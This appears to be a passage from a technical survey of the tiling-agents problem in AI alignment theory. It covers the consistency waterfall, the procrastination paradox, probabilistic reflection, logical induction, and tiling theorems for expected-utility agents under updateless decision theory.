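At the December 2013 workshop, Christiano and Fallenstein found a version of the waterfall without false theorems. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* defines each theory Vn as PA plus the single axiom that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then V(n+1) is consistent. The axiom covers only consistency, where the original waterfall used full soundness, so this version is also called the "consistency waterfall".

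The argument for W0 shows, with small changes, that V0 is consistent if ZFC is. If V1 were inconsistent, V0 would prove that inconsistency. But V0 also proves that V1 is consistent, so V0 would be inconsistent too. The same argument shows that each later theory is consistent. Since every V(n+1) is consistent, the one axiom that Vn adds to PA is true, and so every theory in the sequence is sound.

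An agent would like to know much more about its successor's theory than that it is consistent, but consistency is enough for Π1 statements, which say that a checkable condition holds for all numbers, or for all times. If V1 proved a false Π1 statement, the condition would fail at some particular time. V1 could also prove that failure, by running the check for that time, and so would be inconsistent. V0 proves that V1 is consistent, so V0 can conclude that any Π1 statement V1 proves is true. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", which qualifies if a program could determine whether the world still exists at a given time.

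The theories get weaker along the line, because V0 proves V1 consistent and V1 cannot prove this itself. Logicians measure the overall strength of a theory by an ordinal, and an agent further down the line never has a larger one. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, which is why the line in the countdown ended. Here that fact limits the loss of strength, because the ordinals must stay the same from some level on, so all the later agents have similar mathematical strength. Fallenstein conjectured that the ordinals stay at the level of PA from the start, but had not had time to check.

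The first agent can prove its own link in the chain by checking one number, but PA cannot prove that every link holds. If it could, V0 would be inconsistent. A reader who doubts ZFC can replace the condition with "n does not encode a contradiction in V0". If V0 were then inconsistent, it would be equivalent to PA, to PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, or to some later theory built in the same way. Anyone who accepts that all of those theories are consistent must also accept that V0 is consistent.

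The trust cannot be made much stronger. A known limit concerns 2-consistency, which is stronger than consistency because it also forbids a theory to prove certain false sentences. No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from this limit and studies more complicated sequences, which no program could list. These don't help an agent, which has to be able to work out which theory its successor will use.

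### How expected utility fits

Most goals do not have the form "for all times, a checkable condition holds". The suggester-verifier agent, for instance, compares two expected utilities. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) showed that discounting can put this comparison into this form.

Let EU(o, a, t) be the expected utility, between 0 and 1, that the agent receives t steps from now if it takes action a after observing o. Each step has a weight γ(t), and all the weights together have a finite sum. The agent may take action a in place of its fallback action f(o) if it can prove

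Σ γ(t) · EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γ(t) · EU(o, f(o), t)

where both sums run over all future steps. No finite calculation can check an infinite sum directly. But the inequality is equivalent to a statement about finite sums, for all numbers m and k:

[sum of γ(t) · EU(o, a, t) up to step m] + [all the weight after step m] ≥ [sum of γ(t) · EU(o, f(o), t) up to step k]

The left side uses a utility of 1, the best possible, for every step after m, and the right side uses 0, the worst possible, for every step after k. These assumptions favor the new action, so they cannot make it look worse if it is at least as good. If it is worse, the weight on the remaining steps eventually becomes too small to offset the difference.

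Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the fallback action brings 0.5 at every step. A new action that brings 0.4 at every step passes the test after three steps, because the left side is 0.35 + 0.125 = 0.475 and the right side is 0.4375. It fails after four steps, when the left side is 0.4375 and the right side is 0.46875. If a claim of improvement is false, the test always fails after some finite number of steps. If a program can compute all the quantities as exact fractions, the claim is therefore a Π1 statement, and an agent that uses Vn can accept a successor's proof of it in V(n+1).

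### The procrastination paradox

An agent that does not discount the future can fall into a trap. Suppose its only goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. It can press the button now, or it can do nothing and face exactly the same situation at the next step, running the same code.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent that needs a button pressed at some point considers doing nothing. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent need not press it now. It does nothing, repeats this reasoning at every later step, and never presses the button.

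Fallenstein and Soares gave it a formal version with the suggester-verifier agent. The agent makes the same observation o at every step. Pressing has an expected utility of 1, and waiting has the expected utility of whatever the agent does at the next step. The fallback action is to press. To wait, the agent needs a proof that

EU(o, wait) ≥ EU(o, press)

Suppose that its theory T trusts itself. Then T can prove the inequality:

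1. At the next step, the agent will either press or wait. If it waits, T proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing.
2. If the agent presses at the next step, waiting now is worth as much as pressing, by definition.
3. If the agent waits at the next step, then T proves the inequality. T trusts itself, so the inequality is true.
4. In both cases, waiting now is at least as good as pressing.

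The verifier accepts this proof and the agent waits. If it waits at every step, the definition in line 2 only equates the value of waiting with itself, so nothing ever gives waiting any value.

The waterfall leads to the same result even though it is consistent, whereas any T that trusts itself is inconsistent and can prove anything. Let agent n wait if Wn proves that someone will press the button later. Wn proves that agent n + 1 will either press or have a proof in W(n+1) that someone will. Since Wn trusts W(n+1), it proves that someone will press in either case. So every agent waits, and the theorem they all rely on is false. The same argument shows that the theories in any endless sequence that a program can list cannot all be true if each fully trusts the next, though they may all be consistent.

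The waterfall's agents are waiting for a later agent that must press the button itself. Their theory falsely implies that some later number encodes a contradiction in ZF, and the agent at that level could no longer trust a successor to press the button. If ZF is consistent, no such number exists, so no agent in the line is ever forced to press it.

An agent that uses ZFC at every step presses the button at once by default, because it has no reason to wait. ZFC does not include its own soundness schema, so line 3 of the proof fails. Fallenstein and Soares therefore described the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. The lack of self-trust that stops an agent from making a safe rewrite also stops it from always leaving the button to its future self.

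Polymorphism and the true theories avoid the trap too. With polymorphism, the agent has to prove that someone will press the button within κ + 1 steps. K cannot prove this for an agent that waits now, because the theorems of K also hold when κ is 0, and that agent does not press within one step. With the true theories, "someone will eventually press the button" is not a Π1 statement, because no finite check could refute it. The agent therefore cannot rely on its successor's proof of it and presses the button itself.

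A reader of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, doubted that there is a problem to solve. The reader argued that the agents' reasoning has a step from each agent to the next but no base case where someone presses the button, which is possible only if the line of successors can go on forever. In a finite universe, or with a countdown built in by the first agent, someone will eventually press. The diagnosis is correct, and a countdown does remove the paradox, but the agents can then no longer trust an endless line of successors. Discounting also removes the paradox and gives up less. If pressing one step later is worth only nine tenths as much, line 2 of the proof fails and the agent has a reason to act now. The paradox is therefore more a test for theories of trust than a forecast about real machines. A theory that lets every agent in the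 line prove a false claim of success is flawed, whether or not any real line would be endless.

The probabilistic system that Christiano and his colleagues proposed to get around the Löbian obstacle fails this test in almost the same form, so the problem is not limited to formal proof.

### How the repairs compare

| Approach | Endless? | Are its theorems true? | Safe from procrastination? | Which of the four wishes does it meet? |
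|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC at every step | No | Yes, if ZFC is sound | Yes | None |
| Countdown from T7 to T0 | No | Yes, on the usual assumptions | Yes | None |
| Waterfall | Yes | No | No | Endless trust |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | Yes, for every κ | Yes | Endless trust and self-trust, for goals it can certify step by step |
| Sequence of true theories | Yes | Yes, if ZFC is consistent | Yes | Endless trust, for Π1 goals |

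No approach in the table has equal treatment of proofs or coherent general belief, which no consistent theory can have. The two waterfalls also lack self-trust. An agent that uses W5 or V5 can approve a successor one level up, but not an exact copy of itself. It has to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code.

Polymorphism lets an agent approve its own unchanged code. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, Yudkowsky argued that it still fails in spirit, since the agent can trust later versions of itself only because they come later. The post illustrates this with an agent that faces a hard decision and sees a copy of itself in the same situation. The copy works out the answer and takes action a. The agent knows that its copy takes only provably safe actions, so it would save time by taking a too. But the copy's proof covers κ steps, and the axiom of K lets the agent conclude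 only that a is safe for κ−1 steps. The agent must prove safety for κ steps before it may act, so it has to solve the problem itself.

A reader of the post objected to letting an agent imitate a copy. The reader imagined a reliable predictor that tells the agent, "You are about to take action a." An agent that trusts itself would infer that a is safe and then take it, whatever a is. The post's author accepted the point and added the condition that the copy must have reached its decision by its own work, or at least through a chain of imitation that starts with an agent that did. The problem is the same missing base case as in the procrastination paradox, but among agents that exist side by side.

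### Tiling in causal graphs

The proofs so far assume that the parent can simply put the successor's code in place. Soares (2014) asked in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* what the parent must know about the physical world. A causal graph represents each variable as a node and each direct influence as an arrow. The parent is a node that receives an observation and influences other nodes, one of which can become the successor. Soares kept the three conditions from the earlier proof with Fallenstein: the successor must follow the suggester-verifier rule, have a fallback policy at least as good as the parent's, and use a sound theory. He added a physical condition, that the parent's action must make the chosen node run the successor's program. The parent can approve the successor if it can prove all four conditions.

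In practice a parent can rarely be certain of the physical condition, because hardware may fail, a cosmic ray may flip a bit, or another agent may seize the node. Soares therefore replaced the certainty requirement with a comparison of expected utilities. The parent takes the expected utility of a failed installation and the expected utility of the successor's fallback policy after a successful one, multiplies each by its probability, and adds the results. The total must be at least as high as the expected utility of the parent's own fallback policy. Suppose the parent's fallback is to keep a power grid's current settings, worth 0.50, the successor's fallback settings are worth 0.52, and a failed installation is worth 0. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, the total is 0.99 × 0.52, or about 0.515, so the parent can go ahead. With a failure rate of 5 per cent, the total is 0.494, which is too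 low.

Soares also described Botworld, a simulated grid world that meets the physical conditions. Its robots carry programmable processors, and a robot that knows the rules well enough can prove that a robot it builds will run the program it chose.

The result makes the physical assumptions precise but leaves the logical one unchanged, so the parent must still prove that the successor's theory is sound. That theory cannot be the parent's own, so the designer needs either a countdown or one of the endless sequences, with its restrictions.

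### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver, who took part in the December workshop, tried to change the condition under which an agent may act. He added to a theory a new predicate, "assertible", which applies to any sentence that has a perfect rational justification. The theory's rules allow inferring "A is assertible" from A, but no general principle allows the reverse. The theory also doesn't apply the law of excluded middle, which says that every sentence is either true or false, to sentences about assertibility.

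Weaver left these principles out to avoid the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. With the principle for going back from assertibility to truth, the falsehood of L would imply that L is not assertible. But that is L itself, so L would also be true. Without the principle, the argument shows only that L is false, and no contradiction follows.

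In return, the theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The argument goes through an arbitrary proof line by line, showing that the axioms are assertible and that each inference from assertible sentences yields another assertible sentence. The theory can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. This does not violate Gödel's theorem, because the theory still cannot prove that it is consistent. If the theory of arithmetic that Weaver starts from is sound, the enlarged theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

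Weaver then gave agents a new rule. If an agent may take an action after proving A, it may also take that action after proving "A is assertible" (□A). The agent can now act when its assistant reports a proof of A, or when it can prove only that either A or □A holds. If it proves that every case of a general statement is provable, the general statement is assertible and the agent may act on it. This is about as close to coherent general belief as a consistent theory can come.

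Weaver acknowledged that the rule does not settle the case of parent and child, where the parent must approve in advance every judgement the child may make. One workaround is to forbid the child to act, so that it can only prove theorems and report them. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean putting part of its source code off limits.

If the child has to act, Weaver's solution resembles polymorphism. He introduced an endless list of unspecified numbers κ1, κ2, κ3, each greater by one than the next. Agent 1 may act if it can prove that its action makes the goal "assertibly assertible", with the word repeated κ1 times, and for agent 2 the number is κ2. When agent 1 reasons about a proof by agent 2, it adds one "assertibly". Since κ2 + 1 is κ1, agent 1 may create agent 2. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, so the κs cannot all be ordinary. Weaver called the approach "admittedly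 nonstandard" and suggested thinking of κ1 as a very large number. He doubted that the problem as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it had any standard solution. The true theories of Christiano and Fallenstein change the problem by restricting the goals, so they do not refute him.

Weaver's agents give up a law of logic and also any guarantee that one of them will eventually press the button. Agent 1's justification requires only that agent 2 will take some permitted action, and creating agent 3 is a permitted action. The derivation therefore allows the agents to keep passing the button to new successors forever.

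### Logics without introspection

Ahrenbach proposed to block Löb's theorem itself by giving up a property its proof needs, that □A implies □□A. For knowledge, philosophers call this property positive introspection, which means that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Ahrenbach's "Löb-safe" logics drop it for both knowledge and belief. They also drop the principle that an agent is always aware of what it does not believe, because this would bring positive introspection back.

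The logics keep the rules that whatever an agent knows is true and that an agent never believes a contradiction. To tie belief to evidence, Ahrenbach added a requirement, which is stronger in one logic than in the other. In the stronger logic, an agent that believes something cannot also believe that it doesn't know it. In the weaker one, the agent may believe this but cannot know it. Ahrenbach used a small model to confirm that Löb's theorem fails in these logics, since an agent in the model believes "if I believe p, then p is true" without believing p.

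Whether losing positive introspection matters depends on the agent. People often fail to notice what they know, so a logic of human knowledge can do without it. A proof-based agent cannot drop the corresponding property, because any theory that can check proofs mechanically has it. Even an agent that does not rely on proofs might need positive introspection, since it has to be able to look up what it believes when deciding whether to rewrite itself. Ahrenbach did not construct a successor or show that an agent with such a logic would approve one, so the Löb-safe logics remove the contradiction but do not yet give a parent grounds to trust its successor.

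## Does reasoning with probabilities remove the obstacle?

Löb's theorem is about proof, and A1 refuses to build its child because it cannot prove that their shared theory has no false theorems. People seldom require proof before they act. An engineer who is 99.9 per cent sure that a colleague's calculations are right will usually build the bridge, and an agent that reasons with probabilities might approve its child on similar grounds.

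Probabilities also weaken diagonalisation. The program D makes any predictor wrong by printing the digit that the predictor did not name. If the predictor can instead give probabilities, D prints whichever digit was given the lower one. But if the predictor gives both digits 50 per cent, neither is less likely, so D cannot contradict the prediction this way.

### A system that almost knows its own probabilities

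Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász turned this idea into a logic in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). An assignment P gives every sentence a probability. P must be coherent, which means that every theorem of a base theory such as PA has probability 1 and that, for any φ and ψ,

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ)

Contradictions then have probability 0, as a reader of *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* showed. If q is a contradiction, then "q and q" and "q and not q" are both equivalent to q, so P(q) = P(q) + P(q). We can picture a coherent P as weight spread over complete theories, each of which contains every sentence or its negation. P(φ) is the total weight of the theories that contain φ. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes this picture precise.

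The language also has a symbol for P itself, so that sentences can be about probabilities. Inside the language, P('φ') stands for the probability of φ. The reflection principle connects this symbol to the real P. For all fractions a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If P assigns a conjecture a probability of 0.62, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.6199 and 0.6201. The principle covers every margin, however small, but it never makes P assign probability 1 to a statement of the exact value.

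The condition must use strict inequalities. If it used ≤ instead, we could take any theorem φ, for which P(φ) = 1, and set both a and b to 1. P would then have to assign probability 1 to the claim that P('φ') is both greater than 1 and less than 1.

Now take a sentence G that means "you assign me a probability of less than 30 per cent", where "you" is P. There are three possibilities:

- If P(G) is below 0.3, then by the reflection principle P is certain that it is below 0.3. That is what G means, so P(G) is 1, which is not below 0.3.
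- If P(G) is above 0.3, then P is certain that it is above 0.3 and therefore that G is false. P(G) is then 0, which is not above 0.3.
- If P(G) is exactly 0.3, the principle tells P only that the value lies very close to 0.3. P can give a probability of 30 per cent to its being slightly lower, and no contradiction follows.

So P(G) is 0.3. From outside we can see that G is false, because 0.3 is not less than 0.3. P cannot assign probability 1 to the exact value of P(G), because it would then have to assign probability 1 to G being false, and P(G) would be 0 instead of 0.3.

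MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language like that of arithmetic still cannot define its own truth exactly, but it can describe the probabilities of its own sentences as accurately as one likes, short of exactly. *How to express self-referential probability* takes a different approach, from philosophy. It builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth and leaves some sentences without a single probability. For such a sentence, the theory may establish only that the value lies somewhere from 0 to 1.

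### Why the proof gives no algorithm

To show that a suitable P exists, we can start with any coherent candidate and collect all the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P('φ') < b" about the candidate. The candidate may not give probability 1 to all of these statements itself, so it may not be in the collection. The reflection principle requires a P that belongs to its own collection.

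Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is one if the collections meet three conditions:

- No collection is empty. We can always read the symbol P as the candidate and give probability 1 to whatever is then true.
- Each collection contains the averages of its members. If two assignments are certain of a statement, their average is certain of it too.
- The collections survive limits. Suppose a series of candidates approaches P. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so do the later candidates' values, and a limit of assignments that are right about those candidates is right about P. This is where the proof needs the strict signs.

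The sentence G shows the idea in one dimension. If the candidate gives G less than 0.3, the assignments in its collection give G the value 1. If it gives G more than 0.3, they give 0. At exactly 0.3 they can give anything from 0 to 1. On a graph this is a high line, a vertical drop at 0.3 and a low line. It has to cross the diagonal where input and output are equal, and it does so at 0.3. (Reflective oracles rest on the same theorem.)

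The theorem guarantees that P exists, but no program can compute it, even roughly. P gives 1 to every sentence that PA proves and 0 to every sentence that PA refutes, so a program that approximated P could separate the two groups, which logicians have proved impossible. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a LessWrong post about the result, therefore did not count the Löbian obstacle as solved. It listed two missing pieces: a version of the theory that a program could compute and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

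### Where Löb's proof breaks

Stuart Armstrong, who took part in MIRI's workshops, checked in April 2013 whether Löb's theorem still holds in this setting. He replaced "φ is provable" with "φ has at least a certain probability" and followed the usual proof.

Suppose the system can show that if φ has a probability of at least 80 per cent, then φ is true. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L has a probability of at least 90 per cent, then φ". The system can reason as follows:

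1. Suppose that L has a probability of at least 91 per cent. L is equivalent to the implication, so the implication has the same probability.
2. The system is certain that L has a probability of at least 90 per cent. (It had to give up a small margin here, because it does not know its own probabilities exactly.)
3. From lines 1 and 2, φ has a probability of at least 91 per cent. That is more than 80 per cent, so φ is true.

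The system has now shown that if L has a probability of at least 91 per cent, then φ. In the original proof, the corresponding line was L itself, but here L has a threshold of 90 per cent. The result just proved does not cover the case where L's probability is 90.5 per cent, so the system cannot infer L and the proof stops. Other choices of numbers narrow the gap between the two thresholds but never close it.

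Armstrong also had a counterexample showing that Löb's theorem fails for this system, which the missing proof alone did not establish. P(0 = 1) is 0, so by the reflection principle the system is certain that this probability is below 90 per cent. It is therefore certain of the sentence "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 90 per cent, then 0 = 1", because it is certain that the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held, the system would have to accept that 0 = 1.

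Suppose the child writes a pair only if the pair has at least a 99 per cent probability of being correct. The parent is certain that the pair 3 and 5 falls below this threshold, so it is certain that the child will not write it. A1 could not take this step when it had to rule out the same pair in the example with the two registers.

The same reasoning gives a graded version of the soundness schema. For every sentence φ, the system assigns a probability of at least 99 per cent to the implication "if φ has a probability of at least 99 per cent, then φ". If P(φ) is below 99 per cent, the system assigns probability 1 to that fact, and so to the implication. If P(φ) is 99 per cent or more, the implication is at least as probable as φ, because it follows from φ.

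But a parent needs a statement about all its successor's actions, and confidence in each action does not imply confidence in an endless series of them.

### The button again

Losing Löb's theorem also leaves some self-referential sentences unsettled. The theorem shows that Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability, is provable. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a post revisiting the 2013 paper, grew out of an attempt to analyse probabilistic versions of Henkin's sentence, such as "this sentence is probably true". Let H be the sentence "H has a probability of more than 30 per cent". If P(H) is 1, the system is certain that H's probability is over 30 per cent, so it is certain of H. If P(H) is 0, the system is equally consistent in rejecting H. The reflection principle favours neither answer, so the system can believe H with nothing to support the belief except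 the belief itself.

The procrastination paradox comes back through such beliefs. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions a short report by Fallenstein on the subject, *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*. Suppose the agent at each step n waits if the system gives a probability of at least 90 per cent to the sentence Bn, "someone will press the button after step n". Otherwise it presses the button itself. A short argument shows that nobody ever presses it:

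1. Suppose that for some n, Bn has a probability of less than 90 per cent.
2. B(n+1) covers fewer steps than Bn, so its probability is also less than 90 per cent.
3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain of line 2. It is therefore certain that the agent at step n + 1 will press.
4. Bn then has a probability of 1, which contradicts line 1.

So Bn has a probability of at least 90 per cent at every step, and every agent waits. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same argument applies to agents that wait only when the probability is 1.

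If every Bn has a probability above 90 per cent, the system is certain that the agent at each later step, considered individually, will wait, yet it still expects some agent to press. The rules of coherence allow this because they only require probabilities to add up over finitely many cases. The waterfall had a similar flaw, since it proved that some number encodes a contradiction but could also rule out each particular number.

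Discounting would probably remove the paradox here too, as one participant suggested in the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*. But the same participant was unsure that we should want to discount. If later steps count for less and less, then for some t, a wonderful civilisation that lasts t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

### Prices for mathematical sentences

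*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) supplied one of the missing pieces, a process that a program can carry out. The paper deals with uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. For example, one can find out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 by calculating, without any new observations. Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

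Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the price on day n is 40 cents, the reasoner gives the sentence a 40 per cent probability that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly produces theorems.

A trader is a program for profiting from mistakes in the prices. It must compute its trades for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. We value its holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that the theorems proved so far allow. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below a fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

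A trader can make money without understanding the sentences. If φ costs 40 cents and "not φ" costs 45 cents, it can buy both for 85 cents, and one of them will pay $1. If gaps like this kept appearing, the trader could profit from them forever, so the gaps must shrink in a logical inductor. Other traders enforce other patterns. For example, if no fast program can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

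The algorithm that sets the prices has three parts:

- It goes through a list of all the fast traders and gives each a limited budget, so that none can run up unlimited debts.
- It combines them into a single large trader, in which traders further down the list count for less. If any one of them could exploit the market, the large trader could too.
- Each day it finds prices at which the large trader gains almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The permitted gain on day n is 2^−n, so the total over all days stays below $1.

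Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a simpler relative of Kakutani's, guarantees that suitable prices always exist. Because only finitely many sentences are traded on any day and the prices need only be approximate, the program can try lists of fractions one by one until it finds one that works, whereas the earlier logic had no such search procedure.

Brouwer's theorem applies only if each trader changes its orders gradually as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever it costs less than 50 cents and sell it otherwise, and no price would balance the market. Under this rule, the price of a sentence like G converges. For the series of sentences "on day n, this sentence costs less than 30 cents", the price approaches 30 cents and gets so close that no fast trader can predict which side of 30 cents it will fall on.

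A logical inductor also learns to trust PA to some extent. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, and any large enough n, the inductor gives a probability close to 1 by day n to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols. It can do so long before anyone could check all those proofs. An inductor based on PA can learn to trust ZFC in the same way. But its probability that PA is consistent with no limit on proof length stays strictly between 0 and 1, so it does not violate Gödel's theorem. A parent whose successor searches for proofs only up to some length might need only the limited claim.

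### What self-trust covers

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's price for a sentence today approximately equals the price it expects to set on a given later day. It never expects to find tomorrow that a sentence is likelier than it thinks today. They also proved a stronger property, which they call self-trust. Roughly, for a probability p,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

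Suppose the inductor now assigns φ a low probability. It still assigns φ a probability of at least 95 per cent conditional on its later self assigning φ more than 95 per cent. This resembles the soundness schema, with a later probability above 95 per cent in place of provability.

The exact theorem is slightly weaker, because trusting the later self is sometimes a mistake. Let φ be the sentence "my later self will give this sentence a probability below 50 per cent". If the later self gives φ 50 per cent or more, φ is false. The present self can see this, so it does not trust the later self about φ in that case. The theorem avoids the problem by blurring the threshold at p, so that the inductor has to trust its later self only about probabilities that are not exactly at the threshold.

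*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version of the paper, describes logical inductors as placing "strong trust in their own reasoning process". This trust has several limits as a reason for approving a successor.

The later self in the theorem is the same market after more days of trading, with the same theorem prover. A successor with new code is a different program, so the theorem does not cover it unless the parent has some other reason to think the successor's beliefs will match the market's.

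These properties hold only as n grows, and no program can compute how long they take to appear. An insulin pump controller that used a logical inductor would eventually trust its later judgements about doses, but nobody could work out when it would be safe to rely on that trust. The algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues compared it with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an uncomputable ideal whose method of weighing many experts has been useful in machine learning.

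A logical inductor has beliefs but takes no actions, and it does not choose which sentences to think about. An agent that trusts its later beliefs about φ still needs an argument that its later choices will be good.

### The attempts of 2018

The obvious design for such an agent takes whichever action its logical inductor expects to bring the most utility. A first theorem about this design, from 2018, showed that under certain assumptions the agent eventually expects no gain from handing its next few choices to another algorithm. The proof required the agent to work out all of the other algorithm's actions in advance, so it covered only "blind" algorithms, which cannot react to events. An agent that can trust only successors it can predict in this way does not satisfy the Vingean principle.

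The theorem also covered only a fixed number of steps. At any finite time, the agent never quite trusts itself completely, and its small doubts add up over many steps. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of sticking to a plan at each step is only about 37 per cent sure of sticking to it for 100 steps.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a post by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, tried to avoid both problems by looking only one step ahead. At each step the agent chooses an action and a successor. Diffractor argued that an agent that maximises expected utility will always choose a successor that does the same, if four assumptions hold:

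1. The expected utility of "I take an action" equals the expected utility of the particular action that the agent will take.
2. The environment is fair. It responds to what the agent does and not to the method by which the agent decided.
3. The agent can find out what any rival policy would do next, and copy it.
4. The agent trusts its later expectations, even on the supposition that its later self takes some particular action.

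A guessing game illustrates the first assumption. The agent chooses heads or tails, and an excellent predictor wins if it guesses the choice. An agent that treats the guess as fixed gives each choice an even chance of winning, but it also knows that it always loses. Its expected utility is 0.5 for either choice and 0 for "I take an action". An agent that calculates its expected utility *given* each choice gets 0 in every case, so it satisfies the assumption. A reader added that an ordinary reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take, would also satisfy it, because it would come to believe that its choice causes the predictor's guess.

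For the third assumption, Diffractor imagined an agent that is rewarded for performing a dance but only half remembers the steps. Another policy would perform the dance correctly. If the agent cannot find out what that policy would do, it has a good reason to turn itself into that policy. Otherwise, it can copy each move without changing itself.

Under these assumptions, the later agent picks the action and successor it judges best. It can copy any move a rival would make, so it expects to do at least as well as the rival. The present agent trusts that expectation and therefore has no reason to hand control to the rival, and it can conclude this without knowing which action the later agent will choose.

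Diffractor was not satisfied with the proof. The proof needs the equalities to hold exactly, but a logical inductor satisfies them only in the limit, so the doubts that build up over a long chain remain. The proof also conflicts with exploration. To judge what would happen given some action, the agent must assign that action a reasonable probability, and one way to ensure this is to try actions at random now and then. But an agent that does this does not always pick the best action, so the comparison with the rival fails. Diffractor also did not know how the agent would handle the procrastination paradox.

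The fourth assumption drew the sharpest objection. A reader pointed out that some true sentences can never be proved, and that a logical inductor does not become certain of these even in the limit. Diffractor replied that the proof concerns only which action the agent takes, which the later agent will already have settled. This reply answers the example but does not prove the assumption, and Diffractor later reported being less confident that such trust holds for every supposition.

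The 2018 work provided a computable theory of belief with a good account of self-trust, but no proof that an agent built on it would tile. New tiling theorems for expected-utility agents did not appear until 2025.

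## When does an expected-utility agent have no reason to modify itself?

A proof-based parent must prove a successor safe before approving it, whereas an agent that maximises expected utility can leave its successor alone as long as it expects no gain from changing it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, used this weaker requirement to prove tiling theorems for expected-utility agents. They started from Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem fails for probabilities. They called their results mathematical sketches.

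An agent can be modeled as a series of moments, each of which makes a single decision. One moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if, in an agent with those properties, earlier moments trust later ones. Trust depends on which modifications are possible. For example, the controller of an insulin pump may trust its later self when it could change only the evening dose, but not when it could also change how often its later self measures blood sugar.

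A single property rarely tiles by itself. Suppose the controller keeps every dose below a safe maximum because its goal is to keep the patient well. If it might lose that goal, it might also stop enforcing the maximum. An argument that the maximum will last therefore has to show that the goal will last too, and usually most of the design.

The definition also applies to two different agents. If the first is a person and the second an AI system, the question is whether the person can justifiably rely on the system. If the roles are reversed, the question is whether the system will let people correct it or shut it down, which researchers call corrigibility. Demski and colleagues hope to address both questions eventually, but their theorems cover only a single agent at different times.

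### The same behaviour without the modification

A policy specifies an action for every observation the agent could make, with its memory counted as part of the observation. A self-modifying action also fixes the agent's response to some other observation. For example, a robot could solder its own circuits so that it will turn left at the next junction. It could produce the same outward behaviour by pretending to solder and then choosing to turn left. The effective policy replaces every self-modifying action with such a pretence and includes the fixed responses. Demski and colleagues assume that every modification is certain to work and exclude problems in which modifications conflict or go on forever.

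No agent design can tile in every possible world. If someone pays a million dollars to any robot that physically alters its own circuits, even the best robot has a reason to do it. Every tiling theorem therefore needs a fairness assumption, as Diffractor's did in 2018. Under this assumption, the environment can penalize an agent for an action such as walking east, which the agent can avoid, but not for running C++ code instead of Python.

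Under Policy Fairness, the first such assumption in the paper, two policies are equally good in expectation whenever they have the same effective policy. This rules out some ordinary reasons for rewriting code as well as the strange ones. If a power grid's control program finds a faster version of itself that gives the same responses, it cannot count the saved computing time as a gain under this assumption.

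### Deciding as if in advance

The theorems concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A standard example, counterfactual mugging, shows what it is for. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it works out whether you would have paid on heads, and gives you $100 if you would have. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

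½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45

But once you know that the coin has landed on heads, paying only loses you $10, and under the two most popular decision theories you should refuse. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory evaluates it by what you should expect on learning that you had taken it. An agent that follows either theory would modify itself before the toss to pay on heads, so neither theory tiles here.

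A UDT agent chooses its response to an observation by expected value under its original beliefs, called its prior. It therefore pays when the coin lands heads and has no need to modify itself.

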